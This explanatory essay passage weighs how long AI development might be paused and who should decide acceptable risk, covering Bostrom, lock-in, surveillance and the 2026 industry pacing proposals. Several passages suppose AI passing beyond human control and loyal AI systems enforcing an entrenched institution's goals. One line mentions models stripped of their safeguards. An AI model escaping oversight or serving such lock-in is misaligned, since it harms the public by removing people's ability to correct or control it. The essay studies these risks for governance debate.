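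Bostrom would place the delay between building a system and fully deploying it. He expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers can study the finished system, so he favours reaching that point quickly and then pausing, often for months or a few years. Broad social reform doesn't fit this schedule, because access to a powerful model could speed up alignment research but would not end a country's corruption within a year.

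### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

Someone has to decide at what level of risk to stop waiting. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue that research on extreme risks relies too heavily on the values of a small, unrepresentative group. They want a more diverse field and more democratic control over decisions about such risks. They also warn that fear of catastrophe can lead governments to take dangerous emergency measures.

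The physicist Adrian Kent raised a similar objection in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000), after scientists assessed whether a particle collider might destroy the Earth. Kent thought it unsatisfactory for scientists chosen by those in charge of such experiments to decide by their own standards how much risk was acceptable. An AI executive who judges a model safe enough to build is likewise deciding how much risk is acceptable for everyone else.

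The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes an open letter, organised by the Future of Life Institute, that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. Over 50,000 people had signed the letter.

A government could seek the public's consent to advanced AI without first making the country equal, for example by having randomly chosen citizens hear the evidence and make recommendations. But citizens of one country would be deciding on a risk to the whole world. They could also approve a dangerous project, so consent does more to make a decision legitimate than to make it safe. Wider participation could still improve safety if outsiders noticed errors that a like-minded group had missed.

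### Could safety require oppressive government?

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far, humanity has drawn helpful or mixed technologies, but it might one day draw a black ball, a technology that destroys civilisation by default. One of his examples is a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from ordinary materials. Among billions of people, a few would use it, and no existing police force could stop them all.

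Bostrom argues that surviving such an invention could require constant surveillance of nearly everyone. If the danger came from states that had reasons to use the technology or race to build it, the world would need a global authority strong enough to restrain them. On this view, safety comes close to requiring competent governance, though that governance need not be honest or accountable. A tyrant with the same powers could prevent the disaster but also crush all opposition, a danger Bostrom acknowledges. His 2026 paper lists a drift towards totalitarianism, secret projects and a shift of AI work to the military among the ways that enforcing a pause on AI could go wrong. Cremer and Kemp worry about emergency measures of this sort.

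How much surveillance is needed to prevent an AI catastrophe depends on how many people could cause one. Training a frontier model takes a large data centre, so inspectors can monitor those sites rather than the public. Monitoring data centres would no longer be enough if dangerous models could run on home computers. Governments that want to avoid mass surveillance therefore have a strong reason to act while a few companies still control the most dangerous models.

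### Could AI make today's inequality permanent?

Some writers worry about AI even if it does exactly what its owners want. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that a dominant institution with advanced AI could preserve its goals for millions of years or longer. Past rulers died, their successors changed course, and soldiers or officials sometimes disobeyed. An institution run by AI could store its goals digitally, check the copies for errors and rely on loyal AI systems to enforce the goals. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill also warns against locking in one set of values too early.

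If this happened in a very unequal world, the people who already held power could keep it indefinitely. Gradual disempowerment would make it easier for them to do so, since institutions that no longer needed workers would have less reason to listen to them. The order of reform and AI development would then matter a great deal, because a society that built advanced AI first might never get another chance to reform.

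However, Finnveden and his co-authors argue mainly that lock-in is feasible, which does not establish how likely it is. Lock-in would require one institution, or several cooperating, to overcome every serious rival. Reformers could also lock in their own mistakes.

The danger of lock-in is a better reason to protect political rights before advanced AI arrives than to equalise incomes. People who still control their government can redistribute income later, but may be unable to regain that control if they lose it. The most urgent reforms would therefore be secure elections, independent courts and limits on who can command AI systems used by the army and police. These reforms are demanding, though much less so than ending inequality. They would be worthwhile even if AI never caused an accident, so the case for them does not depend on whether unequal societies build unsafe AI.

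### What people propose now

The main proposals from inside the industry would slow AI by months rather than make it wait for broad reform. On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier labs published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". The signers included senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) and numbered 1,324 a few days later (Willison, 2026). The letter, reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. It does not say when those tools should be used, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that it does not ask for a pause.

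Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by pressing on although both would be better off if they cooperated. In a September letter released by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI urged the labs to cooperate. They wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, so they did not think their own narrow reforms were enough.

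Anthropic's Dario Amodei has made the most detailed proposals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous AI from the weak models of the time. He thinks an extra year or two now, spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. He adds that the public needs time to deliberate, but he does not make wider reform a condition for continuing AI development.

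In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a federal law. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, summarises its five parts:

- Companies at or near the frontier would assess the risks whenever they began to train a model or use it internally.
- The government or licensed testers could block a model's training or release.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the labs.
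- Labs would have to wait before using a much stronger model to improve the next one.
- Models that passed set levels of capability would need matching gains in safety and security.

The waiting period would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could extend it. Amodei still rejects a general pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first.

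Anthropic's own commitments are smaller. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to make future models more capable, and it has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes the gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days as a sign of commercial pressure. Parekh notes that Amodei calls these steps experiments.

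In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. If AI passed beyond human control after six more generations of models, one 14-day wait per generation would add only 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, which is within the range Amodei says would help. By comparison, a common rule on speed in Gan's race model extended the dangerous period from 18 months to 69.

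Such short waits do very little harm. Even with Bostrom's figures for the deaths that delay would cause, an 84-day wait would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from 10% to 9.5%. It is unclear whether so short a wait would cut the risk even that much.

Häggström wants Anthropic to stop whatever its rivals do, whereas Amodei wants the law to make every lab wait longer. In Gan's model, one lab slowing down alone achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would, which supports Amodei on this point. But the model leaves out the possibility that a leading lab's decision to stop would alarm the public and politicians enough to bring about such a rule.

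Other critics distrust the plan's origins. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that David Sacks, a White House adviser, calls it "regulatory capture" that would favour large labs over startups. Limiting the law to companies near the frontier would meet much of this objection, but it would leave a gap, because safety advocates worry about smaller models that people can download and strip of their safeguards.

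Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the industry should not shape its own regulation, however sincere its leaders are. He was responding to Amodei's first essay, in which Anthropic volunteered to host outside evaluators. He points out that bank supervisors can work inside banks because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators without that backing might seek jobs at the labs they were supposed to check, where the pay is much higher. Amodei's November plan would give the evaluators legal backing, which answers part of this criticism, but better-paid jobs at the labs would still tempt them.

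Amodei's law concerns only AI companies and would not make the wider society more equal or less corrupt. But it would still need an agency capable of lengthening a waiting period against the wishes of some of the world's richest companies. Narrow reform can also be slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Eleven weeks after his September essay, VandeHei and Allen found that it had led to no new laws.
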